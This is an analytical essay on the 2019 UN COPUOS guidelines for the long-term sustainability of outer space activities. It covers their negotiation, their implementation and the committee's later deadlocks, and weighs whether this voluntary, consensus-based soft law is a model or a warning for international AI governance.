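# The UN space sustainability guidelines as a soft-law precedent for AI governance

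## What the 21 guidelines say and how they were negotiated

The Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities (the LTS Guidelines) are 21 voluntary recommendations on how states and satellite operators should act in orbit. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted them in June 2019. The guidelines cover licensing, the tracking of satellites and debris, collision avoidance, re-entry, solar storms, training and research. None of the committee's 92 member states, which include Russia, China and the United States, objected to the final text. The guidelines are therefore one possible precedent for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where many international commitments by states and companies are also voluntary.

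The guidelines address a shared problem. Useful orbits are limited, more and more states and companies use them, and a single collision, whoever causes it, can scatter fragments that endanger everyone's satellites.

### COPUOS and the treaty beneath the guidelines

COPUOS has been a permanent committee of the UN since December 1959, as the German journal Vereinte Nationen (2020) notes. It reports to the General Assembly and has two subcommittees, one scientific and technical, the other legal. It decides by consensus, so it adopts a text only if no member state objects. A state that does not favour a text can let it pass by staying silent.

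The guidelines are soft law, meaning written norms that set expectations of conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. COPUOS had used this form before, when it adopted guidelines on limiting space debris in 2007. The General Assembly endorsed them that December.

The non-binding guidelines build on a binding treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes each state responsible to other states for its national activities in space, including private ones, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise its private operators. But it does not specify what counts as adequate supervision. Sergio Marchisio, a space lawyer, co-chaired one of the expert groups behind the guidelines. On a 2016 panel, transcribed in Secure World Foundation's *Where Do We Go From Here?*, he argued that non-binding texts such as the guidelines can guide states in applying treaty provisions that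 are too general to apply on their own.

### The preamble and the four groups

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the committee's secretariat, published the official edition, *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities*, in 2021. The preamble defines long-term sustainability as "the ability to maintain the conduct of space activities indefinitely into the future" while giving all countries equitable access to the benefits of space and keeping the orbital environment fit for later generations.

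The guidelines are "voluntary and not legally binding under international law", and they are not to be read as "giving rise to any new legal obligation for States". States are still expected to implement them "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", according to their needs and capabilities. States with more technical capability should put more emphasis on implementation; those without it should build it up, and may ask others for help. No inspector checks compliance. A state with concerns about implementation should raise them with the other states directly involved, and COPUOS is told of the outcome only if those states consent. Any member may propose revisions.

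The guidelines themselves fall into four groups.

| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policy and regulation | 5 | National space law, supervision of operators, radio frequencies and orbits, registration of space objects |
| B. Safety of operations | 10 | Contact points, orbital data, debris monitoring, collision checks, space weather, trackable design, re-entry, lasers |
| C. Cooperation and capacity-building | 4 | International cooperation, exchange of experience, training, public awareness |
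| D. Research and development | 2 | Research into sustainable uses of space and into long-term control of debris |

Guideline A.3, on supervision, restates the Article VI duty and adds detail. A state should encourage its operators to acquire the technical competence to fly safely, to write safety requirements for every phase of a mission, and to assess and reduce the mission's risks to sustainability. An operator's top management should commit to sustainability and name a contact whom the authorities can reach about urgent measures.

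Group B is the most technical. Guideline B.4, for example, covers conjunctions, which are close approaches between two objects in orbit. It says states should have conjunctions assessed for every spacecraft that can change course, during all phases of controlled flight. The steps are to improve the estimate of where the objects are, screen current and planned trajectories for possible collisions, determine the risk, and decide whether the spacecraft needs to move. Operators that cannot do this themselves should seek help from a 24-hour service.

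Guideline B.4 gives no figure for an acceptable collision risk. States left the common criteria to a later "dedicated international consultative process", and they put similar clauses into the guidelines on registration, on sharing orbital information and on checks before launch. Under guideline A.4, operators should remove dead satellites from low Earth orbit, or at least leave them where they will not stay in that region for long, but this guideline gives no figures either. COPUOS's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2019) notes that the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a technical forum of space agencies, had already set a limit of 25 years in orbit after the end of a mission and a 90 per cent probability of successful disposal. Guideline A.2 only advises states to consider using that forum's recommendations.

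The guidelines also vary in how strongly they are worded. Most use "should", but under B.5, which covers collision checks before launch, states are only "encouraged to advise launch service providers" to consider making these checks.

Guideline B.9 covers satellites and rocket stages that fall back to Earth out of control. A state should have procedures for warning other states or the UN Secretary-General as soon as practicable when one of its hazardous objects is coming down, and should update the forecast. If it detects someone else's object first, it should tell the owner. If nobody knows whose object it is, it should share the information more widely. States with tracking equipment should help one another improve the prediction. Once debris has landed, the state with jurisdiction over the object should advise the affected state and, if both agree, help find, identify and recover the pieces.

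### From a chair's proposal to 21 agreed texts

The guidelines began as a French initiative. Gérard Brachet, a French space official who chaired COPUOS in 2006 and 2007, thought the committee needed shaking up and proposed long-term sustainability as a subject. On the Secure World Foundation panel, Brachet recalled flying to Geneva in early 2008 to brief the Conference on Disarmament, where talks on preventing an arms race in space had stalled. UNOOSA had advised against the trip because it wanted to keep security questions out of the committee's work. Brachet found that the disarmament delegates had no idea what COPUOS was doing. He expected COPUOS to get further than they had because it would work step by step from the bottom up. But it had to be reticent about security. Brachet remarked that in discussions of sustainability "nobody is using the word security", although everyone knew that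 security was part of it.

COPUOS set up a working group in 2010 under Peter Martinez of South Africa. UNOOSA's *Adoption and background of the Guidelines* gives its task as identifying areas of concern, proposing measures and producing voluntary guidelines. Four expert groups wrote the first drafts. UNOOSA's *Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* lists their themes as the use of space for sustainable development on Earth; debris, operations and space situational awareness (knowing where objects in orbit are and where they are heading); space weather; and regulation. Private companies took part in the groups' meetings. Secure World Foundation's *February 2014* (2014) records that the experts had 33 preliminary guidelines by early 2014, with more than 30 countries contributing.

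National delegations then took over the drafts from the experts, and the negotiations became political. Russia proposed its own drafts on actively removing debris and on securing ground and information infrastructure, according to a December 2014 fact sheet by the Secure World Foundation. The working group also ran out of time twice. SpaceNews reported two-year extensions, first to 2016 and then to 2018.

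Countries new to space worried instead that sustainability rules would become barriers to entry. The COPUOS report for 2019 shows that this worry persisted. In the discussion of debris, some delegations insisted that new space actors should not carry burdens left by the established ones, that responsibility for clearing debris should vary with each state's space activities, and that new measures should not create "undue barriers for new space actors". They were speaking of debris rules in general, but several parts of the LTS Guidelines address the same concern. These include the sliding scale of effort in the preamble, the whole of group C, and guideline A.2, under which regulators should limit the cost of compliance and consider transition periods suited to a country's technical level. Guideline B.8, on making satellites easier to track, affects the small, cheap spacecraft with which many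 newcomers begin. Its drafters added a paragraph on the importance of such craft to developing countries and recommended no minimum size.

In June 2016 COPUOS agreed on a first set of 12 guidelines and gave the working group until 2018 to finish the rest. That October, Marchisio described the agreed texts as concise and practical, and credited the bottom-up method for this. Marchisio was more worried about the remaining drafts, saying that some were "much more aggressive", touched on sensitive matters and had both conceptual and wording problems.

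The Scientific and Technical Subcommittee next agreed on a preamble and nine more guidelines, at a session held from 29 January to 9 February 2018 (dates from COPUOS's *Report of the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee on its fifty-fifth session*, 2018). UN documents contradict accounts that deny this agreement, such as that of Robin Frank, a former NASA lawyer, who in June 2019 described the effort to agree on the nine as "not successful". The working group's chair issued all 21 texts in July 2018 as COPUOS's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2018), with a note that they were the ones "on which consensus was reached". Russia and China, which had most reason to dispute that consensus, accepted it in writing a year later.

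When the COPUOS working group's mandate expired in June 2018, 21 guidelines had every state's consent but no official standing, because they had not been adopted. The group could not agree "on how to refer the preamble and guidelines" to the General Assembly, in the committee's words as quoted in *Report on COPUOS LTSSA* (Schildknecht, 2019). Nor could it settle the final report due to the committee. A draft of that report had existed since December 2014, but as early as September 2016, according to a paper by the group's chair, some delegations held that its content would depend on the guideline talks.

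The obstacle was a second document, A/AC.105/C.1/L.367, containing seven draft guidelines that had not reached consensus. SpaceNews reported that their subjects included proximity operations (flying one spacecraft close to another), the active removal of objects from orbit, and the use of space solely for peaceful purposes. *Working Group on the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (Schildknecht, 2018) also listed ground infrastructure, intentional destruction and objects that no state has registered. These subjects bear on military interests. For example, a spacecraft that can approach and remove a dead satellite could do the same to a rival's working one. People familiar with the talks told SpaceNews that COPUOS had not approved the 21 guidelines in 2018 because Russia wanted the seven drafts added.

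### The deal of June 2019

André Rypl of Brazil, who chaired the 2019 session, began sounding out delegations in February. COPUOS's *The Way Forward for LTS*, the discussion paper that resulted, proposed adopting the 21 guidelines without reopening their text and creating a new working group to continue talks on the seven. Rypl also addressed the newcomers' fear, using the motto "sustainability as enabler" to explain that the aim was to help countries do more in space at lower cost and risk.

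When the session opened on 12 June, two blocs disagreed about the new group's purpose. Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted it to work on the implementation of the agreed guidelines "and related aspects". In COPUOS's *Proposal on the Modalities of the Working Group* (2019), Russia, China and Nicaragua, later joined by Belarus and Pakistan, asked for a group with no end date that would review the guidelines every five years and have the seven drafts in its workplan. They wanted COPUOS to create it at the same session, "together with the adoption" of the 21 guidelines.

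On the opening day of the session, Russia and China were already offering to accept adoption of the guidelines in exchange for concessions, and they received some of what they asked for. This qualifies Frank's account, in which Russia and China at first opposed adoption, China then stayed out of the argument, and an isolated Russia gave way at the last minute. Frank may well be right that Russia was isolated.

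South Africa chaired the informal talks that fixed the terms, and the wording softened between two of its drafts, both published by COPUOS. In an earlier version of *Draft report language for consideration by delegations*, the new group's work "shall" take the rival proposals into consideration. The version of 5 p.m. on 19 June has "could" instead of "shall", and "possible new guidelines" instead of "new guidelines".

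The final decision follows the later draft closely. COPUOS adopted the preamble and the 21 guidelines unchanged and set up a second working group with a five-year workplan. The group was to study challenges and consider possible new guidelines, share experience of implementation, and build capacity in emerging space nations. This gave Russia a forum where the seven drafts could still be discussed, though the group did not have to take them up and was not permanent. In exchange for adoption, the Western states accepted five more years of talks that went beyond implementation.

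Accounts also differ on whether the committee adopted the guidelines on 20 or 21 June 2019. The COPUOS report gives no separate date for the guidelines, but the formal date is 21 June, when the committee adopted the report, with all the decisions in it, at its 769th meeting. The earlier date probably comes from the drafting, because the adoption paragraph already appears in a draft chapter dated 19 June, and the Spanish version, COPUOS's *Proyecto de informe* (2019), has a processing date of 20 June.

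In December 2019 the General Assembly, in resolution 74/82, "welcomed with appreciation" the adoption of the guidelines and the creation of the second working group. Rypl had hoped the Assembly would adopt or endorse the text, arguing that such political support does much to promote compliance with a non-binding instrument.

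## The case for the guidelines as a model for AI

Hardly anyone has made this case in print. Many works on AI governance look for precedents, but no prominent one appears to cite the LTS Guidelines. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 59 examples of institutions that could serve as models. The examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency, the CERN physics laboratory and the commission that sets international food standards, but not COPUOS. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents from civil aviation, climate science, health, finance and arms control, also without COPUOS. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws its lessons on voluntary safety schemes from aviation and nuclear power.

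The *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, has the same gap. Its annex lists UN instruments that apply or could apply to AI, and none of them concerns space. But the annex is based on a survey, and UNOOSA was not among the 44 bodies that replied, so it is possible that nobody considered the guidelines.

Work that mentions both the LTS Guidelines and AI tends to be about using AI in space, as in *Space AI* (2025). *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on another contested technology, lists the guidelines among its references. It discusses how several states could coordinate the release of sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere.

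Two related arguments are better known. Verity Harding, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a Cambridge fellow, argued from the Outer Space Treaty. According to Quartz, Harding saw the treaty as a roadmap for AI because rivals concluded it during the Cold War and kept it short by including only what they could agree on. This gave them a framework before anyone landed on the Moon. Harding's argument supports a short binding treaty rather than voluntary guidelines. In reply, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that rules go out of date, so states also need a body that can adjust them. This brings the argument closer to the guidelines. COPUOS has been such a body for space, and with the LTS Guidelines it added detail to the treaty without reopening it.

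The other argument is for soft law in general. *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) defends it as an "agile and effective" approach to governing AI, because legislation moves too slowly for the technology, while a voluntary text can take effect, and change, as soon as the parties agree. The historical evidence, presented in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), comes from environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences, not from space. In Maas and Villalobos's summary, the more successful cases include the organisation that manages internet domain names and the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA, and most originated with scientists, companies or campaign groups. The LTS Guidelines would add a detailed text that rival governments negotiated, but they would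 be poor evidence of agility, since the negotiations took most of a decade.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal for AI, described by Maas and Villalobos, resembles COPUOS in design. It calls for an International AI Organisation in a neutral country that would start with little formality and use soft law to help national policymakers write their own rules. No precedent will fit AI as a whole, and Hausenloy and Dennis warn in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) against trying to "copy-paste" an existing institution, recommending instead that elements of several be combined. The LTS Guidelines could contribute a method in which experts draft first, rivals agree on practice, flexible wording lets unequal states join, and each state then makes the norms binding at home.

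### Agreement without a treaty

The method starts from what is politically possible. Martinez (2018), who chaired the first working group, wrote in *Socialization and Implementation of the UN COPUOS Space Sustainability Guidelines* that COPUOS lacked the appetite to negotiate new binding instruments. Because the problem was urgent, he considered voluntary ones "a pragmatic way forward". On this view, the realistic alternative to the guidelines was no agreement. Martinez also called the guidelines "politically binding" on the states that joined the consensus. A government that ignores them breaks a commitment it made, though not the law.

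Voluntary agreements can also lead to law. In a 2025 statement on non-binding space instruments, the United Kingdom pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty began as a set of non-binding principles. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023), in *One Small Step*, suggested the same sequence for mining on the Moon. States would first add rules on registration and disputes to the LTS Guidelines, then amend the treaty if the rules worked. One reason they gave was that this would avoid the "decade-long deliberations" of a treaty amendment. The original guidelines took almost that long, so this approach might not save time, although revising an agreed text may be faster than writing one.

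Rivals had a reason to agree, because careless operators endanger their own satellites as well as others'. *UNISPACE+50*, an article on how the guidelines evolved, compares this with the radio spectrum, where jamming harms everyone, including the jammer. Voluntary rules are often widely followed in such settings because breaking them is self-defeating. The article leaves open whether outer space has the same property. For AI, the comparison suggests starting with dangers that a state would also bring on itself, such as losing control of a system it built.

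The nearest AI equivalent to the LTS Guidelines is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that 193 states adopted in November 2021. It covers AI systems from research to disposal, and the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination presents it as proof that the UN can set shared values for AI. But the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption. The United States, Russia and China were all members of COPUOS, and all three accepted the LTS Guidelines.

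### Expert drafting and flexible wording

The LTS Guidelines contain companies' best practices as well as governments' because companies joined the discussions. Audrey Schaffer, a US Defense Department official who helped negotiate the text, made this point at a 2019 event, SpaceNews reported. Because experts drafted the text, delegates also had existing practices to bargain over when political negotiations began.

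Some evidence suggests that having technical experts draft the rules, as the COPUOS expert groups did, would suit AI. Maas and Villalobos cite a study by von Ingersleben, who found that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones. The standards bodies where these experts meet are the natural counterpart to the COPUOS groups. One of them, the International Telecommunication Union, had published more than 100 AI standards by 2024 and had another 120 in development, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. Independent experts also drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that AI companies can sign to show that they meet duties in the EU AI Act.

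Technical work can also continue where governments have stopped. Guideline B.4 left out a figure for collision risk, but satellite operators have since agreed on one. Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed version 3.0 of a best-practice guide under which a 1 in 10,000 probability of collision should trigger a manoeuvre, as reported in SpaceQ's *Satellite operators release updated orbital safety guidelines to stay ahead of regulations*.

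Something similar happened with proximity operations, a subject on which COPUOS had failed to agree. CONFERS, an industry consortium initially funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote its own practices for approaching and servicing satellites. It then submitted them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as the basis for a standard, ISO 24330. Martinez (2023), in *Implementing the Long-Term Sustainability Guidelines*, thought that such standards could lead to COPUOS guidelines on the same subject. The corresponding AI arrangement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, under which leading companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks. Governments could later adopt the thresholds that prove workable.

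Martinez wrote that the guidelines are "deliberately imprecise" about how a state should implement them, so that countries with very different legal systems could all accept them. *Legal regime sustainability in outer space* adds an economic explanation, that non-binding agreements have lower compliance costs for governments and companies. The flexibility also suits states at different stages of developing their space law. Established space powers have experienced regulators, but also old laws and institutional inertia. Martinez observed that newcomers often have no space law, which can make it easier for them to adopt current best practice from the start.

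UNESCO has built similar flexibility into its work on AI. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology helps countries find gaps in their laws, skills and infrastructure. In 2024, UNESCO was piloting it in a first group of 50 countries. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, Chile's assessment led to recommendations to update its data protection and cybersecurity laws.

Martinez acknowledged that, because the wording is loose, states may implement the guidelines differently, and operators could then go "regulation shopping", choosing the country with the easiest rules. He proposed more contact between national regulators and agreed measures of how well the guidelines were working. An AI developer that can move its training or headquarters poses the same problem.

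### From voluntary guideline to licence condition

In the final step, a state can give parts of the voluntary guidelines legal force by writing them into its own law, which binds its companies. This is why Martinez said that "non-binding does not mean non-legal". His example was COPUOS's earlier debris guidelines, which show the whole process of hardening (the conversion of a voluntary norm into a binding one).

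Guidelines on space debris began inside national agencies. NASA issued a safety standard on limiting debris in August 1995, according to the National Academies. In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee issued guidelines for its member agencies. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023) cites a presentation the committee gave to the COPUOS scientific subcommittee the next year. COPUOS's own seven guidelines of 2007 drew heavily on the agencies' text. According to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, ISO turned debris practice into an engineering standard, ISO 24113, that national regulators increasingly refer to.

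The norms became binding at the national level. Regulators in several countries, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, now have debris rules for any operator that needs their licence or wants access to their market, as Orbital Radar sets out. Some of these rules are stricter than the original text. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, adopted a five-year limit for leaving low Earth orbit, replacing the space agencies' 25-year limit. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would set common EU rules on debris and collision avoidance, including for foreign operators that sell services there.

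This hardening took two decades and happened country by country. *Looking out for a sustainable space* (2022) noted that even afterwards there were no legally binding debris regulations at the international level. Hardening also depended on the licences that many regulators already issued because of the duty of supervision in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Regulators could attach the new conditions to those licences.

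The LTS Guidelines are at an earlier stage of the same process. In June 2019 an official of Canada's space agency said at an event covered by SpaceNews that Canada was starting to compare its regulations with the guidelines, so that any gaps could inform a reform already under way. At the same event Schaffer called the guidelines "very consistent" with existing US policies and practices. That helps explain why the United States found them easy to accept, but it also means that following them required little change from the country with the largest space industry.

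The closest parallel to this step in AI is the relation between the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the EU AI Act. The code supplies detail for an existing binding law, much as the LTS Guidelines supply detail for Article VI. Conditions on market access could extend the effect beyond Europe. Maas and Villalobos summarise a proposal by Trager and colleagues in which an international body would certify each country's oversight of AI, and member states would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. Aviation already works partly this way. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination points out that the International Civil Aviation Organization cannot enforce its standards, but US authorities can bar a country's flights from US airspace if the country does not meet them.

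In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a US start-up, launched several tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the FCC had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The FCC later fined the company $900,000. The case shows that a national regulator with a licensing law can penalise the kind of conduct that guideline B.8, on making satellites easier to track, is meant to prevent. It is not evidence that the LTS Guidelines themselves work, because the fine was for launching without a licence and came before COPUOS adopted the guidelines.

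The penalty came only after the satellites were in orbit. Martinez treated the case as a warning about activities that cross several jurisdictions, along with that of Beresheet, an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in April 2019 carrying microscopic animals whose presence nobody had documented. He concluded that national regulators needed to coordinate better. Regulators would need the same coordination for an AI model that a company trains in one country and releases from another.

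### Reporting and its gaps

States have no duty to report on how they implement the LTS Guidelines, but some have done so voluntarily. The United Kingdom submitted a paper in February 2020 and an update two years later. Martinez recommended the paper's format as a template for other states. For each guideline, a state describes how it has chosen to implement it, its progress, and its plans. It then adds the lessons it has learned, any legal or technical support it requires, and its capacity-building needs.

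Belgium followed with a report in 2021, and France, Russia and the European Space Agency did so in 2022. Russia's participation counts in favour of the model because Russia had held out longest over adopting the guidelines. But its report covered only guideline A.1, on national regulation. Russia also submitted a second paper on what it considered the "key unresolved tasks" of safety in orbit.

An obvious objection is that this record is thin and that those reporting chose what to include. Martinez names four states and one agency that had reported at a time when COPUOS had 102 members, although other delegations had described their efforts in speeches. Nobody audits the reports, and a state with little to show can stay silent. Martinez cautioned that a country's presence at the talks does not mean it has incorporated the guidelines into its own system. Policymakers in newer space nations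 may not even know of them.

His answer was that reports build up "a kind of social pressure" on other states to show that they are responsible too. In time, a norm that most states follow can become customary international law. With so few reports, this was mostly a hope. The debris guidelines offer a better answer, because they gained their force from licence conditions, which bind operators whether or not their governments report to the UN. A state that files no report may therefore still have acted, but other states cannot tell. That matters more between rivals, because each wants to know that the others are also bearing the burden.

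An AI agreement could copy the guidelines' voluntary standards without copying their voluntary reporting. UNESCO asks its members to report every four years on how they have carried out its recommendations, including the one on AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization goes further and audits how well states oversee their airlines, though it cannot punish the states. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommends learning from such audits when designing AI oversight.

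## The case for the guidelines as a warning for AI

The consensus rule gives every COPUOS member a veto. To avoid a veto, negotiators drop subjects that any state refuses to discuss and soften the wording of the rest. This takes years. The technology changes in the meantime, so the text soon needs revising, but any member can also veto a revision. AI changes faster than spaceflight, so an AI agreement made this way could be out of date by the time states adopt it and very hard to amend afterwards.

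The negotiations up to 2019 support the first part of this argument. COPUOS did not agree on seven draft guidelines on the most sensitive subjects, and it postponed the common criteria that would have made guideline B.4 precise. The claim that the forum then struggles to update its own text has to be judged by what COPUOS has done since.

### The second working group

The 2019 decision let the second working group choose its own terms of reference. These appear in the scientific subcommittee's report for February 2022, more than two and a half years later, though the pandemic caused part of the delay.

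States also disagreed about how far the group should go. Under the 2019 decision, the group was to consider "possible new guidelines". At the 2023 session, nine states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, submitted a paper that read this task more narrowly. Payload's *COPUOS Update on Sustainable Use of Space* reported their view that the group should identify subjects that might benefit from guidelines, but not negotiate or draft them. A future working group, with its own terms of reference and workplan, could do the drafting. On that reading, a gap that the group noticed in 2022 could not be filled by a new guideline until a third group had formed and finished its negotiations.

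By April 2025 the working group had a draft report, COPUOS's *Draft final report of the Working Group on the Long-term Sustainability* (2025). Nearly every page has square brackets, which in UN drafts mark words that some delegations have not accepted. Three of the bracketed passages show the range of disagreement.

| Subject | Alternatives still open in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Areas that new guidelines might cover | "safety" of space operations, or "safety and security" |
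| How states should avoid collisions | Cooperate through "technical transfer", or consider adopting "navigation and anti-collision mechanisms" |
| What follows the group's mandate | Decide later, create a third working group, form expert groups, or extend the existing group |

The first of these was the old dispute over whether COPUOS may deal with security. The second concerned what advanced space states owe the others. Another bracketed passage proposed studying a scheme to compensate developing countries for damage to their satellites. The draft also listed seven subjects, all in brackets, that closely match the seven drafts left over from 2018. They included the destruction of space objects and the security of ground infrastructure. Delegations had not settled whether the list belonged under "Information" or "Recommendations", and the word "Possible" in the heading "Possible Recommendations"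 was also in brackets.

The group cleared these brackets in less than three months. COPUOS's *Decisions to be taken by the Working Group on the Long-term Sustainability* (2025) shows that on 30 June 2025 the group was ready to confirm consensus on the text of its final report. It also recommended its own extension under the same chair and set up an expert group on space situational awareness. COPUOS's *Journal* (2025) records that the full committee endorsed these decisions and adopted its own session report. Consensus could still produce an agreed text, but that text was a report, and the 21 guidelines had not changed in the six years since COPUOS adopted them.

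### Guideline B.1

The seven leftover drafts were always going to be hard to agree on, so Guideline B.1, which every state had already accepted, is a better test of the forum. It asks states to provide up-to-date contact details for their satellites' operators and to share information on space objects and events in orbit. The contact details matter because two operators whose satellites are approaching each other may have only hours to decide which one should move.

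COPUOS adopted guideline B.1 in June 2019 but had no expert group to work out how states should apply it until the summer of 2025. In February 2026 Secure World Foundation, an observer organisation, was still asking for a basic tool, a mechanism for sharing reliable points of contact among operators. Its statement to the subcommittee, *February 2026* (2026), likened this to a "telephone book" and suggested that the expert group could deliver it early.

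The group did not deliver it that year. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reported that in June the group discussed preliminary recommendations for putting guidelines B.1 and B.4 into practice but could not reach consensus on them. It agreed to hold up to four more meetings before the subcommittee's next session in February 2027.

States then disagreed about how to record the discussion. According to a machine-made transcript of the closing meeting, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), Russia asked the committee to delete the reference to recommendations on B.1 and B.4 from the draft session report. The United States proposed saying only that the group had "discussed" them. Russia accepted the verb but still wanted the two guidelines taken out. The United Kingdom objected at first, then checked the record, withdrew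 its objection and said the deletion was correct. Russia may therefore have had a fair point about accuracy. Even so, the committee spent part of the session's last hours deciding whether its report could mention two guidelines it had adopted seven years earlier.

The example is limited evidence. Contact details are the easy half of B.1. The other half, information on objects and events in orbit, is more sensitive because armed forces do much of the tracking. A state also doesn't need a UN recommendation to publish a phone number, and operators can exchange numbers among themselves. The Secure World Foundation advised the group to help those willing to share rather than aim for global compliance. The delay therefore shows how long COPUOS takes to agree on instructions for a principle that everyone already accepts, but it doesn't show that operators cannot reach one another.

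An AI agreement would probably need an equivalent of guideline B.1 early on, such as a list of people at each developer and in each government to call when a system behaves dangerously. If states left the details to a later consensus, the list could take as long to set up as the one for satellites.

### The sessions of 2026

The broader trouble began in February 2026, when the scientific subcommittee adopted only a procedural report, which lists decisions and progress but omits the usual summary of delegations' statements. The strain came from contested language. According to Martinez, the United States had rejected the term "developing countries", which COPUOS had long used, in favour of "countries in special situations". Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) observed in *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* that the difficulty did not seem to come from deep disagreement about space policy. Delegations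 largely agreed on the technical problems, and their discussions of manoeuvres, disposal and debris had become more practical than in earlier years.

The legal subcommittee had already issued a procedural report in 2024, as the document list in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) shows. The events of June were more serious. The second working group, now extended, could not agree on every part of its next workplan and postponed the decision to February 2027. The committee then failed to adopt the report of its own session.

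The transcript shows how the session ran out of time. As chair, Italy had tried a shorter format that summarised common themes and omitted national positions. The United States wanted a clear line between decisions and discussion, and kept the summary paragraphs in brackets. Egypt and South Africa regretted that the draft no longer mentioned developing countries. Russia complained several times that the meeting was moving too fast to follow. The interpreters left before the end. The meeting got through the procedural paragraphs and the decisions, and the British delegate congratulated the vice-chair: "An hour ago we didn't think it was possible". With no time left for the summaries, the chair offered to write one on its own responsibility, using wording that the legal subcommittee had accepted in April. China agreed on condition that this set no precedent. The United States did not agree,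 and Canada asked to see a consolidated text before approving anything.

This dispute was about vocabulary and format and had little to do with space sustainability. But COPUOS needs consensus to adopt its reports as well as its guidelines. Without an adopted report, it had no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, for itself or its subcommittees. The working group was therefore counting on finishing its workplan at a session for which states had not yet agreed on an agenda.

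Martinez wrote in July that Italy would consult members on the agenda, aiming for agreement at the General Assembly in October 2026. The Assembly's Fourth Committee normally handles outer space, and in 2025 it discussed the subject from 29 to 31 October, according to UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025). Unlike COPUOS, the Assembly can decide by majority vote, so sending the agenda there gave states a way around a single veto in principle, though the stated aim was still agreement.

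The opposition has also shifted since 2018. Russia had held out longest against adopting the guidelines, and in 2026 it still objected to particular paragraphs, but it was the United States that refused the chair's proposal for ending the deadlock. A state that benefits from a consensus text cannot be sure that its own next government will want to continue the process.

### How fast the technology moved

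Roughly 1,000 satellites were working in orbit in 2010, when the first working group began. The number doubled while COPUOS negotiated the guidelines, reaching a little over 2,000 by 2019, and grew about sevenfold after the committee adopted them, to around 14,000 by early 2026. In 2025 alone, states registered 2,636 space objects with the UN (UNOOSA, 2026), more than the total number of satellites working when the committee approved the text.

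Most of the growth came from large constellations, in which one company operates hundreds or thousands of satellites. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink constellation in May 2019, about four weeks before the committee adopted the guidelines. The working group's COPUOS draft of April 2025 listed large constellations first among recurring challenges and noted that they still needed a definition. By June 2026, a side event at the committee's session already covered data centres in orbit and satellites that would sell reflected sunlight.

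The guidelines took nine years, from 2010 to 2019, and AI would put far more strain on a process that long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would double 12 times in nine years, growing about 4,000-fold. Few trends last that long, and this one has already slowed since 2023. But even if each doubling took 18 months, the computing power sold each quarter would grow 64-fold over the same period. Chip sales are only a rough guide to what AI systems can do, since better methods get more out of the same chips.

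How much this matters depends on what the rules cover. The steps in B.4 for avoiding collisions are as sound with 14,000 satellites as with 2,000. A general AI guideline, such as one telling developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, might last equally well. A guideline that applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would soon be out of date. Slow consensus therefore pushes negotiators towards general wording, which is easier to agree on and is the only kind that will still make sense when they finish. But general wording gives developers little guidance on the details, which are what changes.

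### The UN's own AI track

The UN has moved faster on AI than this record suggests. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Resolution 79/325 created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups, and the resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Geneva date is 22 months after the Compact's adoption, which is less time than the second COPUOS working group took to agree on its terms of reference.

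But the AI process is at an earlier stage than the space one. The AI panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot recommend rules, and the Dialogue is a place for discussion. Neither has a mandate to negotiate anything like the 21 guidelines. They are closest to where COPUOS was in 2010, when it set up its first working group. In both cases, setting up the bodies was the easy part. Both AI bodies also deal only with non-military uses, much as COPUOS avoided the word "security".

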